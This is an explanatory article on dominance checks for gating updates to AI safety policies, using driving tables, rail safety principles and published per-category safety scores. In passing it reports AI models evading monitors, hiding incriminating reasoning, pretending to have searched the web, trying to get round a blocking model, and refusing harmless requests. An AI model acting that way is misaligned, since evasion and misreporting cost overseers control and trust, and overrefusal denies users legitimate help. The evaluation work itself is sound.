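# Dominance checks for replacing a deployed AI safety policy

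## What a dominance check compares

A dominance check compares an AI system's deployed safety policy with a proposed replacement. The replacement passes if it does at least as well as the deployed policy on every item in a chosen set and better on at least one. In the simplest version, each item is a single test situation. Items can also be categories of situations, or separate measures of harm and usefulness.

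A safety policy is any rule or trained behaviour that decides what an AI system does or permits. Content filters are the simplest kind. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. The live version of the filter is a frozen copy of four lists of intents. To change the filter, its operators edit a clone, and the live copy stays unchanged until the clone has gone through evaluation and human review.

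A chatbot's refusals are also a safety policy, but they come from training, so nobody can read them off a list. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that fine-tuning a model for one narrow task may change its refusals outside that task. Robot and driving controllers decide movements instead of words. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), a robot tries out a new controller over a window of trials and keeps the old one as a fallback. The system compares the two on overall task success and on how often calls to each skill run to completion.

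Each of these examples has an incumbent, the policy now deployed, and a candidate, the policy proposed to replace it. A test case is one situation, such as a prompt or a simulated street crossing, on which both policies run. The grader is the person, program or model that scores each policy's outcome as safe or unsafe.

Language models often do the grading, and their verdicts can change for reasons unrelated to the outcome. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave model graders 750 rewordings of their rules. Three annotators had certified that each rewording kept the original meaning, but verdicts still flipped. Compared with the other graders, GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts flipped least under one set of rules and most under another. A dominance check therefore has to use the same grader and instructions for both policies. Otherwise, a change in score may come from the grader rather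 than the policy.

### Weak and strict dominance

Call the test cases x₁ to xₙ, and let L(policy, x) be the loss when a policy meets case x: a number from the grader, higher meaning worse. The candidate weakly dominates the incumbent if

L(candidate, xᵢ) ≤ L(incumbent, xᵢ) for every i from 1 to n.

It strictly dominates if, in addition,

L(candidate, xᵢ) < L(incumbent, xᵢ) for at least one i.

A candidate policy weakly dominates the incumbent if it is never worse, and strictly dominates it if it is also better in at least one case. (Game theorists use "strictly" to mean better in every case.) An exact copy of the incumbent weakly dominates it, so a check on a replacement usually requires strict dominance. A single regression, meaning a case where the candidate is worse, rules out dominance however large the gains elsewhere. If each policy is better than the other in some case, the two are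 incomparable. These definitions assume that the losses are fixed numbers. If outcomes vary from run to run, the comparison also requires statistics.

The table gives invented scores for a driving controller, from 0 (no danger) to 10 (a severe crash).

| Test case | Incumbent | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁: pedestrian steps out between parked cars | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
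| x₂: cyclist passes on the inside of a turn | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| x₃: car ahead brakes hard in rain | 6 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| x₄: lorry merges from a slip road | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| x₅: temporary lights at roadworks | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| x₆: ambulance approaches from behind | 8 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Average loss | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Highest loss | 8 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Regressions | – | none | x₅ | x₂ |
| Strictly dominates the incumbent | – | yes | no | no |

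Candidate A ties with the incumbent on four cases and improves on x₃ and x₆, so it strictly dominates the incumbent. Candidate B halves the average loss but fails the check because it handles roadworks worse than the incumbent does, with a loss of 4 against 1. Candidate C improves on x₁ and x₆, does worse on x₂, and has the same average as the incumbent. B and C are both incomparable with the incumbent, even though B has a lower average, because dominance does not take averages into account.

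Dominance also can't decide between A and B, since A is better at roadworks and B is better everywhere else. The result depends on which cases are in the set. Adding a seventh case could make A fail, but B would still fail no matter how many cases were added.

Updates that resemble candidate B are common. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of open language models on questions with known answers. It counted negative flips, which are test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In one example, the older model names the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth and its successor answers "howler monkey". When a grader gives only two scores, such as right and wrong or safe and unsafe, weak dominance means zero negative flips. On MBPP, a benchmark of 500 short programming problems,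 the old models solved between 121 and 296, and each of the five updates within a model family broke between 17 and 40 of those, so none of the five would have passed a dominance check on that benchmark. These tests measured correctness on fairly small models, so the numbers do not carry over to safety, but anyone running a check should expect a similar mix of gains and losses.

Some comparisons find improvements and no regressions, as with candidate A. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) studied how self-improving agents should choose a version to deploy after the safety requirements change. In its paired comparison, revalidating at deployment turned 22 unsafe outcomes into safe ones and made none worse on the original test suite.

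### Better on average, no worse anywhere tested, safe enough

People making safety arguments often conflate three claims that the table lists separately: that a new policy is better on average, that it is no worse anywhere it was tested, and that it is safe enough in absolute terms.

B's average of 2.0 weights the six cases equally, but they will not be equally common in real traffic. B loses 3 points at roadworks and saves 3 on average across the other five cases. If roadworks made up more than half of the cases the car met, and the other five were equally common, B would be worse on average than the incumbent. No choice of weights would make A worse than the incumbent. In general, a candidate weakly dominates exactly when it is no worse under every possible weighting of the test cases, because if it regresses on any case, putting all the weight on that case makes it worse overall.

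In driving, the weights come from exposure, meaning how often each scenario arises. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) estimates a vehicle's risk by multiplying exposure by the probability and severity of a crash in each scenario, then adding up the results. A "positive risk balance" is a claim about that sort of total, but sources differ on the comparator. That paper compares the automated vehicle with a state-of-the-art vehicle driven by a human, whereas a definition that *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) takes from an industry white paper requires fewer crashes on average than an average human driver. A vehicle could therefore meet the second standard without meeting the first.

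The claim "no worse anywhere tested" requires no weighting, but it covers only what someone tested. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* notes that its own clean result has this limit, since new scores on the old suite don't remove the need to test combinations that the suite does not contain.

A dominance check also doesn't establish whether a policy is safe in absolute terms. Suppose the car's operator will accept no loss above 5 on any case. The incumbent exceeds that limit on x₃ and x₆. A dominates the incumbent but still exceeds the limit on x₆. B is the only one of the four policies that stays within the limit on every case, and it fails the dominance check.

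France requires automated road transport systems to be, overall, at least as safe as comparable existing ones. The *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025), published by the state transport regulator STRMTG, does not allow a new system to enter service just because it matches an unsatisfactory one. The reference system must also have run for at least two years with a good record. In effect, the regulator requires the existing system to meet an absolute standard before a comparison with it counts.

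Whether a model update counts as safe can depend on the starting point in the same way. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) defines an update procedure as safe if it keeps a chosen property of the model, on average over the data, within a fixed bound δ, whatever new data the procedure receives. Because the procedure might receive no new data, it can be safe only if the starting model already meets the bound. If the model does, leaving it alone is trivially safe. In a dominance check, leaving the model alone always passes the weak test, whether or not the model is safe.

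An absolute standard can be a single number. German railways have mainly used the principle of minimum endogenous mortality, which *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries* (Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues, 2010) explains step by step. The calculation starts from the death rate from natural causes among children between 5 and 15, the age group where it is lowest, at 2 in 10,000 per year. It assumes that a person is exposed to 20 technical systems at once and allows each system 5 per cent of that rate. This gives railways a limit of 1 death per 100,000 people per year, set without reference to any incumbent.

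Absolute wording can also make a rule too strict. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds statements in German rules that, taken at face value, would prohibit automated vehicles, because some risk always remains. Other passages compare automated vehicles with human drivers but set different standards, with one implying "statistically as good as" and another "better than".

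A gate is the rule that turns test results into a decision to deploy or reject. It may test some of these claims and not others. The gate in *Persona Guardrail* accepts a candidate filter that meets preset thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed. Operators compare the candidate with the live filter afterwards, by running both on the same traffic and studying where their decisions differ. A candidate could meet every threshold and still be worse than the live filter on particular cases.

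### Where the idea comes from

The oldest source of the idea is economics, where a Pareto improvement, named after Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Strict dominance is the same definition with test cases in place of people. Engineers similarly replace people with objectives when they compare designs on several of them, such as cost and weight.

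The statistician Abraham Wald applied the comparison to rules for making decisions. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) defines a rule's risk as its expected loss in a given state of the world, including the cost of gathering data. One rule is "uniformly better" than another if its risk is no higher in any possible state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule is uniformly better.

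In one of Wald's examples, a statistician takes nine measurements, normally distributed with the same spread around an unknown true value, and must decide whether that value is below zero. One rule uses the sign of the measurements' mean, and the other uses the sign of their median. When the true value is within a preset tolerance of zero, mistakes carry no loss and the rules tie. Everywhere else, the mean rule is wrong less often. It is therefore uniformly better, which makes the median rule inadmissible.

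Wald could prove dominance for every possible true value because the mathematics covered them all. Someone who runs an AI policy on n test cases has results for only those cases. This is the largest difference between Wald's notion of dominance and the modern version.

Wald also kept average risk separate from dominance, and noted that the weights for an average are often unknown or do not exist. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) connects the two by showing that, under weak conditions, any rule can be matched or beaten in every state by some rule that minimises average risk for some set of weights. Different weights lead to different rules, so dominance can rule out bad options and still leave many others. Choosing among those requires another principle, such as a choice of weights or a preference for the smallest worst-case risk.

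Software engineers make this comparison when they change a program, rerunning old tests to see whether they have broken something that used to work. *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation* (Yoo and Harman, 2010) describes a current version P, a next version P′ and an existing test suite T. The simplest method, "retest-all", runs every test in T on P′. The paper also warns that a change in the specification can make an old test obsolete, because the answer it expects is no longer right. This applies to AI policies too. If a filter starts to allow something its operators have decided to permit, the change will look like a regression until someone updates the test.

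*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) applies the practice to AI agents. It recommends that developers build regression suites from past failures and incidents and hold back any release that reintroduces one, even if the release changes only a prompt, a memory rule or a tool's permissions.

The rail principle is GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". As Knochenhauer and colleagues state it, a new guided transport system must offer a level of risk globally at least as good as that of any equivalent existing system. French regulations now call the principle GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*), and CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2017), the European standard on railway safety, presents it in an annex for information.

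The principle differs from a dominance check because "globally" refers to the total risk, so the supplier may trade one risk against another. If the six losses in the table were the whole risk of a transport system, the incumbent's total would be 24 and the candidates' totals 21, 12 and 24. A and B would pass. C would pass if equality is enough, but the sources disagree on whether it is. STRMTG reads the principle as a ban on making safety worse, while Knochenhauer and colleagues find an implicit demand for improvement in it, and *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* requires the new system to exceed the old one.

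French practice limits these trade-offs. Under STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a supplier may make up for a weakness in one part of the system with a gain in another if it justifies doing so, but it may not count the safety gained when travellers give up their cars for the new line. Collective accidents such as derailments and fires are treated separately from individual ones because of their severity and the public's aversion to them, so a supplier cannot offset a higher risk of derailment by hitting fewer pedestrians. The decree behind the guide also takes account of advances in the state of the art, so the required level of safety can rise while the incumbent stays the same.

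## Choosing what must be no worse

Evaluators must first choose where the candidate policy must do no worse than the deployed one. They can require this on every test case, in every category of cases, or only in total. When losses vary in severity, the check can also compare their whole distribution, from the mildest to the worst. Each comparison needs at least one measure, such as harm, wrongful refusals or running costs. A candidate can pass under one choice and fail under another, so evaluators should choose before they see the results.

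### Cases, categories and totals

Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 1,000 harmful prompts, and a grader marks each response as safe or unsafe. In the invented results below, a "fix" is a prompt that the incumbent handles unsafely and the candidate handles safely. A "break", also called a negative flip, is the reverse.

| Category | Prompts | Incumbent unsafe | Fixes | Breaks | Candidate unsafe |
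|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 400 | 60 | 32 | 2 | 30 |
| Violence | 400 | 40 | 28 | 8 | 20 |
| Self-harm | 200 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 | 64 | 20 | 66 |

The candidate passes on the total because it cuts unsafe responses from 110 to 66. It fails by category because unsafe responses to self-harm prompts rise from 10 to 16. If the company had tested only fraud and violence, the candidate would have passed by category but still failed case by case, with 10 negative flips.

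If both policies are tested on the same cases with the same weights, a candidate that is no worse on any case can't be worse in any category, and one that is no worse in any category can't be worse in total.

A candidate that improves in every category can still have a higher overall unsafe rate than the incumbent if the two are measured on different mixes of prompts. Suppose the incumbent's figures come from a month when half the prompts were about fraud and half about violence. Its unsafe rates are 10 per cent on fraud and 2 per cent on violence, so its overall rate is 6 per cent. The candidate's figures come from the next month, when four fifths of the prompts were about fraud and the rest about violence. Its rates are 9 per cent on fraud and 1 per cent on violence, but its overall rate is 7.4 per cent.

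The verdict also depends on how the cases are divided into categories. If the company merged violence and self-harm into "physical harm", unsafe responses in the merged category would fall from 50 to 36, and the candidate would pass. Finer categories make the check stricter, and it is strictest when each case is its own category. Someone who draws the boundaries after seeing the results can often choose whether the candidate passes.

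A margin is the largest loss on an item that still counts as "no worse". With a margin, passing the check on every case no longer guarantees that the total won't fall. If each case may lose up to 0.05, the average could also fall by up to 0.05. A company that wants no loss in the total has to check the total as well.

### The distribution of losses

A model can do little harm on average and still cause rare disasters. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to a method that trains language models to keep their average "cost", a learned score for harmfulness, below a limit. They want the new model's costs to be stochastically smaller than a reference model's, meaning that the new model is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost.

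To define this for a dominance check, let F_old(t) be the share of test cases on which the incumbent's loss is at most t, and F_new(t) the same share for the candidate. The candidate has first-order stochastic dominance over the incumbent if

F_new(t) ≥ F_old(t) for every t,

with a strict inequality for some t. Quantiles give an equivalent definition. If Q(q) is the loss that a share q of the cases do not exceed, the condition is Q_new(q) ≤ Q_old(q) for every q between 0 and 1. On a test set with equal weights, this means sorting each policy's losses and comparing the worst with the worst, the second worst with the second worst, and so on.

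Second-order stochastic dominance is a weaker condition. For losses, it requires

∫ₜ^∞ (1 − F_new(s)) ds ≤ ∫ₜ^∞ (1 − F_old(s)) ds for every t,

again with a strict inequality somewhere. The integral is the average amount by which losses exceed t, counting zero for cases that stay below it. An equivalent condition is that the average loss over the worst 1 per cent of cases is no higher, and likewise for the worst 5 per cent, the worst half and every other share.

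The driving controllers A, B and C show how the levels differ. Here are their losses on the six test cases, sorted from worst to mildest.

| | Incumbent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted losses | 8, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 7, 6, 5, 3, 2, 1 |
| Average loss | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| No worse on any case | – | yes | no | no |
| First-order dominance | – | yes | yes | no |
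| Second-order dominance | – | yes | yes | yes |

B failed the case-by-case check because of the roadworks, but its sorted losses are never higher than the incumbent's, so it has first-order dominance over the incumbent. It also has first-order dominance over A, which the case-by-case check could not rank against B. C fails at first order because its third-worst loss is 5 and the incumbent's is 4. It passes at second order because its worst loss is lower (7 against 8), its two worst losses add up to less (13 against 14), and the running totals are equal from the third loss onwards.

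Under first-order dominance, the candidate exceeds any given level of severity no more often than the incumbent, which is a strong assurance for someone who cares most about the worst outcomes. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general result that first-order dominance holds exactly when everyone who prefers better outcomes, however they weigh them, would rate the dominant option at least as highly as the alternative.

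Second-order dominance is enough for a smaller group, which *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) describes as risk-averse. For losses, these are people who think going from 7 to 8 is at least as bad as going from 4 to 5, and they would accept C. But suppose pedestrians get hurt at any loss of 5 or more. Someone who cares only about preventing that should keep the incumbent, because it has a loss of 5 or more on two cases and C does on three.

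A lower average loss does not guarantee any of this. A controller with a loss of 10 for the ambulance and 0 everywhere else would have the lowest average, 1.7, but it would fail the dominance check at both orders because its worst loss is higher than the incumbent's.

Most papers, including the one by Nitsure and colleagues, define dominance for scores where higher is better. For losses, the first-order inequality reverses. At second order, the integral must also start from the largest losses instead of the smallest. Reversing only the inequality produces a test that gives priority to the mildest cases. The second-order version for losses is also called the monotone convex order, which *Impossibility of Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Individual Treatment Effects* (2026) describes as a comparison of averages under every non-decreasing convex function.

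A candidate that is no worse on any case is also no worse at first order, first order implies second order, and second order implies an average that is no worse. A no-worse average in every category neither implies dominance at either order nor follows from it. If a category's losses change from 5 and 5 to 0 and 10, its average stays the same, but the distribution fails at both orders. A controller could also swap the incumbent's losses of 2 for the cyclist and 8 for the ambulance, which would leave the overall distribution unchanged but put the cyclist in far more danger. An operator who cares about who bears the risk can require first-order dominance within each category. This implies first-order dominance overall if the mix of cases is fixed, because the overall F is then a weighted average of the categories' F's.

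First-order dominance often leaves two policies incomparable, so researchers have looked for ways to measure how close a policy comes to dominating. Nitsure and colleagues use a violation ratio, which divides the total squared difference at the quantiles where the new policy is worse by the total across all quantiles. It runs from 0, when the new policy dominates, to 1, when the old one does. C's ratio is 0.5 because it is one point worse at one quantile and one point better at another.

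Chittepu and colleagues train with a different quantity, ∫₀¹ max(Q_old(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq, which adds up the improvements and ignores the losses. C would score 1/6 despite failing at first order, and they note that a positive score does not certify dominance. In their experiments, training this way still made models' responses less harmful than the average-cost method did, including on a separate benchmark, and helpfulness remained competitive. The quantity is useful for training a candidate, but a gate would need to check the quantiles where the candidate is worse.

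The choice between averages and tails can change how models rank. Nitsure and colleagues combined eight automatic metrics into one score and compared language models on 5,000 samples. The models' quantiles gave no clear order, while the averages over their worst outputs separated them better. Flan-T5 ranked close to last under the dominance-based methods but sixth by mean win rate, a common benchmark statistic that measures how often a model beats the others but not how badly it fails.

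### Which measures count

If harm is the only measure, a policy of refusing every request weakly dominates every other policy, because it never gives a harmful answer. If wrongful refusals count too, that policy has the worst possible score on them, so it can't dominate any policy that answers even one legitimate request.

The same problem can occur in reverse, with a strict check on both measures keeping a useless policy in place. If the incumbent refuses everything, no candidate that ever causes harm can dominate it, however useful the candidate is.

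A model's rate of refusing harmless requests and its rate of complying with harmful ones are both worth measuring, because one is a poor predictor of the other. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 language models and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032). Airavata refused 40.70 per cent of harmless requests and complied with 11.70 per cent of harmful ones. Llama-3-8B did better on both measures, at 11.12 and 0.30 per cent respectively.

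That result compares unrelated models, whereas a dominance check usually compares two versions of the same one. It therefore doesn't establish that a candidate can easily improve on harm without refusing more. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and also found little correlation between the two measures overall. Within families of models that rarely broke safety rules, however, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5 per cent of them, against an average of 11.9 per cent across all the models. An update within a family may therefore reduce harm but also refuse more harmless instructions.

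A new model can improve on every listed measure and still be worse on one that the list leaves out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra reports a "Pareto improvement" over the previous model because Astra handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. It also reports that Astra's monitorability has decreased, meaning that people and programs reading its written reasoning are less able to detect misbehaviour. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in that reasoning, and under adversarial testing it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. If monitorability is on the list, neither model dominates the other.

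Each extra measure makes dominance rarer. If a candidate has an even chance of being no worse on each of k measures, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all of them is 2⁻ᵏ, which is 1 in 8 for three measures and 1 in 8,192 for thirteen. A good candidate has better odds, but even with a 90 per cent chance on each of thirteen measures, it passes them all only about a quarter of the time. Real results are seldom independent, because a change that reduces one kind of harm often reduces others. This usually makes passing every measure more likely than it would be if the results were independent.

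Adding measures, like adding test cases, can't undo a regression, so a team can block almost any candidate by adding measures, or let one pass by dropping the measure it fails. Combining the measures into one score, for instance by counting one harmful answer as twenty wrongful refusals, makes any two policies comparable. But it also lets a gain on one measure offset a loss on another, which the dominance check was meant to prevent.

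### OpenAI's comparisons by category

OpenAI publishes scores by category when it updates ChatGPT, so its reports show how often real updates would pass. On 3 October 2025 it replaced the 15 August version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, with one trained to respond better to people in distress. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of responses that model graders judged not to break OpenAI's content rules. The test conversations are deliberately difficult, so the scores do not measure how often either version fails in ordinary use.

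| Category | 15 August | 3 October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent hate | 0.800 | 0.853 | +0.053 |
| Personal data | 0.876 | 0.908 | +0.032 |
| Harassment/threatening | 0.653 | 0.706 | +0.053 |
| Sexual/exploitative | 0.785 | 0.910 | +0.125 |
| Sexual/minors | 0.906 | 0.959 | +0.053 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 | −0.008 |
| Hate/threatening | 0.780 | 0.791 | +0.011 |
| Illicit/non-violent | 0.720 | 0.800 | +0.080 |
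| Illicit/violent | 0.782 | 0.834 | +0.052 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | +0.469 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | +0.653 |
| Self-harm/intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | +0.059 |
| Self-harm/instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | +0.085 |

Twelve categories improved, and the unweighted average rose from 0.746 to 0.878. The update still fails a category-by-category check that allows no margin, because the score for extremism fell by 0.008, which could easily be noise. Results also worsened on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, where accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44 and the rate of made-up answers rose from 0.49 to 0.52.

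Sixteen days later, OpenAI published new scores for the same two versions, using a slightly different list of categories. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the extremism score rises from 0.922 to 0.978, one self-harm category ties, and the other eleven improve. On these figures, the October version strictly dominates the August one. The update fails the dominance check on one set of scores and passes on the other, which is a good reason to be careful with differences of less than a percentage point.

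That document mainly introduced two new models. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, compares with its predecessor as follows.

| Category | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit/non-violent | 0.865 | 0.860 | −0.005 |
| Personal data | 0.966 | 1.000 | +0.034 |
| Harassment | 0.815 | 0.747 | −0.068 |
| Sexual | 0.906 | 0.895 | −0.011 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
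| Hate | 0.883 | 0.839 | −0.044 |
| Violence | 0.946 | 0.930 | −0.016 |
| Sexual/minors | 0.953 | 0.901 | −0.052 |
| Illicit/violent | 0.954 | 0.934 | −0.020 |
| Self-harm/intent | 0.959 | 0.958 | −0.001 |
| Self-harm/instructions | 0.979 | 0.950 | −0.029 |
| Mental health | 0.466 | 0.684 | +0.218 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.812 | 0.785 | −0.027 |

OpenAI calls the two models' safety "comparable" and mentions "light regressions" for harassment, hateful language and disallowed sexual content. Scores fell in ten of the thirteen categories, but the unweighted average fell only from 0.885 to 0.883 because the gain on mental health offset nearly all the losses.

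The other new model, GPT-5.1 Instant, scores higher than the August version of GPT-5 Instant in all thirteen categories but lower than the October version in five. It would pass a dominance check against the August version but fail one against the October version, which is the one users had. The check should therefore use the policy in operation as the incumbent, even when a company has always reported an older baseline.

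More recent updates also mix gains and losses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol, which became a ChatGPT model in August 2026, with the version of GPT-5.5 Instant that it replaced. Scores fell in six of eight categories of disallowed content, but OpenAI found only two of the falls statistically significant: gore (0.827 to 0.765) and sexual content (0.970 to 0.914). OpenAI added a safeguard for sexual content outside the model, and the scores do not reflect it. Users use the model and its safeguards together, so a check on the model alone can fail an update that leaves users no worse off, or pass one that weakens the safeguards.

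### A rule that allows no offsetting

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, apply a much stricter rule to AI agents that write new instructions for themselves after a failure. Software that the agent can't edit decides which instructions to keep. Where possible, it replays up to three recorded failures and up to two protected cases, which are sessions where the agent did well on at least some metrics. All metrics run from 0 to 1. If Δⱼ(sᵢ) is the change on metric j in case sᵢ, the new instruction must satisfy

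Δⱼ(sᵢ) > −0.05 for every replayed case and every metric,

and must raise its target metric by at least 0.05 on at least one of the failures. A separate check reruns the whole collection of stored cases with all the current instructions in place. It fails if any case drops by 0.05 or more on any metric, whatever the gains elsewhere.

Of 383 instructions that the software rejected after a replay, 211 had improved on the failure that prompted them but made a protected case worse. In one case the task-completion score fell by 0.60. A rule based only on the original failure would have kept all 211. Some of these regressions may be noise, since agents behave differently from run to run and a result near the margin could pass or fail by chance. The software probably also missed some regressions, because each replay included at most two protected cases.

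If OpenAI had applied the same margin to its categories, the October 2025 update would have passed and GPT-5.1 Thinking would have failed on harassment and on sexual content involving minors. The margin would be far stricter if it were applied to single cases that a grader marks as safe or unsafe, because it would allow no negative flips. OpenAI's tables do not show how many such flips the improved categories contain.

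The harness's metrics measure how well the agent does its tasks. Tayebati and colleagues say the rule can't exclude safety violations that nobody measures. The metrics also omit cost. Running agents with the harness cost 1.72 times as much as running them without it, so the harness would not dominate the plain agent if cost were included.

The margin also allowed a gradual decline. On AppWorld, a benchmark of app-based tasks, agents running GPT-5.6 Luna scored an average of 0.017 higher with the harness than without it over the first quarter of the tasks. By the last quarter they scored 0.016 lower with it, and the average number of active instructions had grown from 13 to 70. Every instruction had passed its own check. The check on stored cases couldn't have caught the decline, because it covered only recorded failures and allowed any drop smaller than 0.05.

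## Building the test set and running both policies on it

The choice of test cases can favour one policy. For example, a test set built from the incumbent's past failures makes almost any replacement look like an improvement. The grader also makes errors, and when real regressions are rare, most of the apparent ones may be grading mistakes.

### Running the comparison

Evaluators should fix the cases, the grader's instructions and the decision rule in writing before they see any results, just as they should the measures and categories. A written plan also makes later corrections visible. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in use and froze their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Afterwards they found that their plan gave the previous model's rate of made-up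 facts as 74 per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7, an error that made their method look better. They also corrected a mistake in a rival method, and the number of categories where their own did better fell from eight of nine to six. Readers can judge these changes because the paper gives the results from before and after the corrections.

Both policies should start each case from the same state. For a chatbot, that state is the conversation so far. Williams and colleagues cut off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. The earlier replies still come from the old model, so the method tests how the new model continues a conversation that the old one began.

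An agent's starting state also includes files, permissions and whatever its tools return. To replay coding sessions, Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. A second model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. When the simulator had none of these aids, the rate was 11.6 per cent.

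The incumbent has to run in the test environment too, because the environment can change how a model behaves. For example, in "calculator hacking", a model uses its browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched the web. The previous model did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 live responses. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but its live rate was 35.2. Comparing the previous model's live rate with GPT-5.4's simulated rate would therefore have wrongly suggested a large improvement. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live system. To limit such errors, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5, so that distortions common to both largely cancel.

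If a policy can respond differently to the same case, evaluators can't tell from a single run whether a failure is a regression or bad luck. They should run each policy several times per case and compare failure rates, which also lets them pair the results by case and detect smaller differences. Both policies need the same number of runs. A policy that fails 2 per cent of the time has a 9.6 per cent chance of failing at least once in five runs, so counting cases with at least one failure would penalise whichever policy ran more often.

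The same grader should score both sets of outputs without knowing which policy produced them. Old scores are a poor substitute for a new run because tests and graders change. For example, one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often a model tries to get round a second model that has blocked one of its commands. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5 per cent of runs on the original test and 7.3 per cent on a slightly updated version.

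Part of the test set should stay hidden from everyone who trains or tunes the candidate. A team that tries many versions and keeps the best one tends to overestimate its performance. For this reason, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares the winner's reported score with a reference from fresh data. The attacks in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) produced systems that ranked first on a reused test but not on held-out data.

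OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports near-perfect scores for GPT-5.2 on two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material such as an email. Both tests came from the same data as the model's training, and OpenAI notes that they don't measure how well the model handles new attacks. For Astra, OpenAI wrote several alignment tests after training had finished, so the model could not have trained on them.

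### Three pools of cases

A test set needs three kinds of cases. Target cases are the ones the update was meant to fix, and they show whether it fixed them. Held-out cases of the same kind show whether the fix extends beyond the examples that prompted it. The regression pool contains cases that the incumbent already handles, and it shows what the update broke.

In *REPORT-OPS*, Konate, Akewar and colleagues (2026) used all three pools to update an agent that writes reports about a supercomputing centre. The agent's policy sets out what evidence each claim needs and when the agent must qualify or withhold a claim. In one test case, a user asks whose account caused an outage. The records identify only a faulty piece of software, so the agent should decline to name anyone.

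After a round of failures, a language model proposes a limited change to the policy, which a person can approve or reject but not edit. The gate then accepts the change only if it

- fixes at least 10 per cent of the failing target cases,
- does not lower the pass rate on the held-out cases, and
- breaks at most 10 per cent of the regression cases.

Konate and Akewar's team set these thresholds before the first update. Two language models graded each report from 0 to 100 without being told which agent or configuration had written it, and a report passed if its average score was at least 80. Across three agent models and five rounds, the gate accepted ten of 15 changes and kept the old policy the other five times.

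The experiment compared this method with the same kind of local change without the gate, and with three other approaches.

| Update method | Failing target cases fixed | Change on held-out cases (points) | Regression cases broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 2.56% | 0.00 | 3.03% |
| Refining the final answers | 78.63% | −1.33 | 9.09% |
| Changing the whole prompt | 87.47% | +6.67 | 9.76% |
| Local policy change, no gate | 91.17% | +9.33 | 6.06% |
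| Local policy change, with gate | 91.17% | +9.33 | 0.00% |

Refining the final answers fixed more than three quarters of the target cases but made results on the held-out cases slightly worse. A test with only target cases would not have shown the decline. The gate eliminated the observed breaks without losing any fixes.

The evidence for the gate is thin, however. Even with no update, 3.03 per cent of the regression cases broke, because the agents' outputs vary and each case had only one output per run. One break in 33 cases gives 3.03 per cent and two give 6.06 per cent, so the gate's whole advantage could come from a couple of cases. Konate and colleagues also point out that the gate doesn't guarantee zero breaks, since it would accept a break rate of up to 10 per cent.

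That allowance makes the gate looser than a dominance check, but a rule allowing no breaks would have been hard to use here. If each of 33 cases had a 3.03 per cent chance of breaking at random, the rule would reject an unchanged policy almost two times in three.

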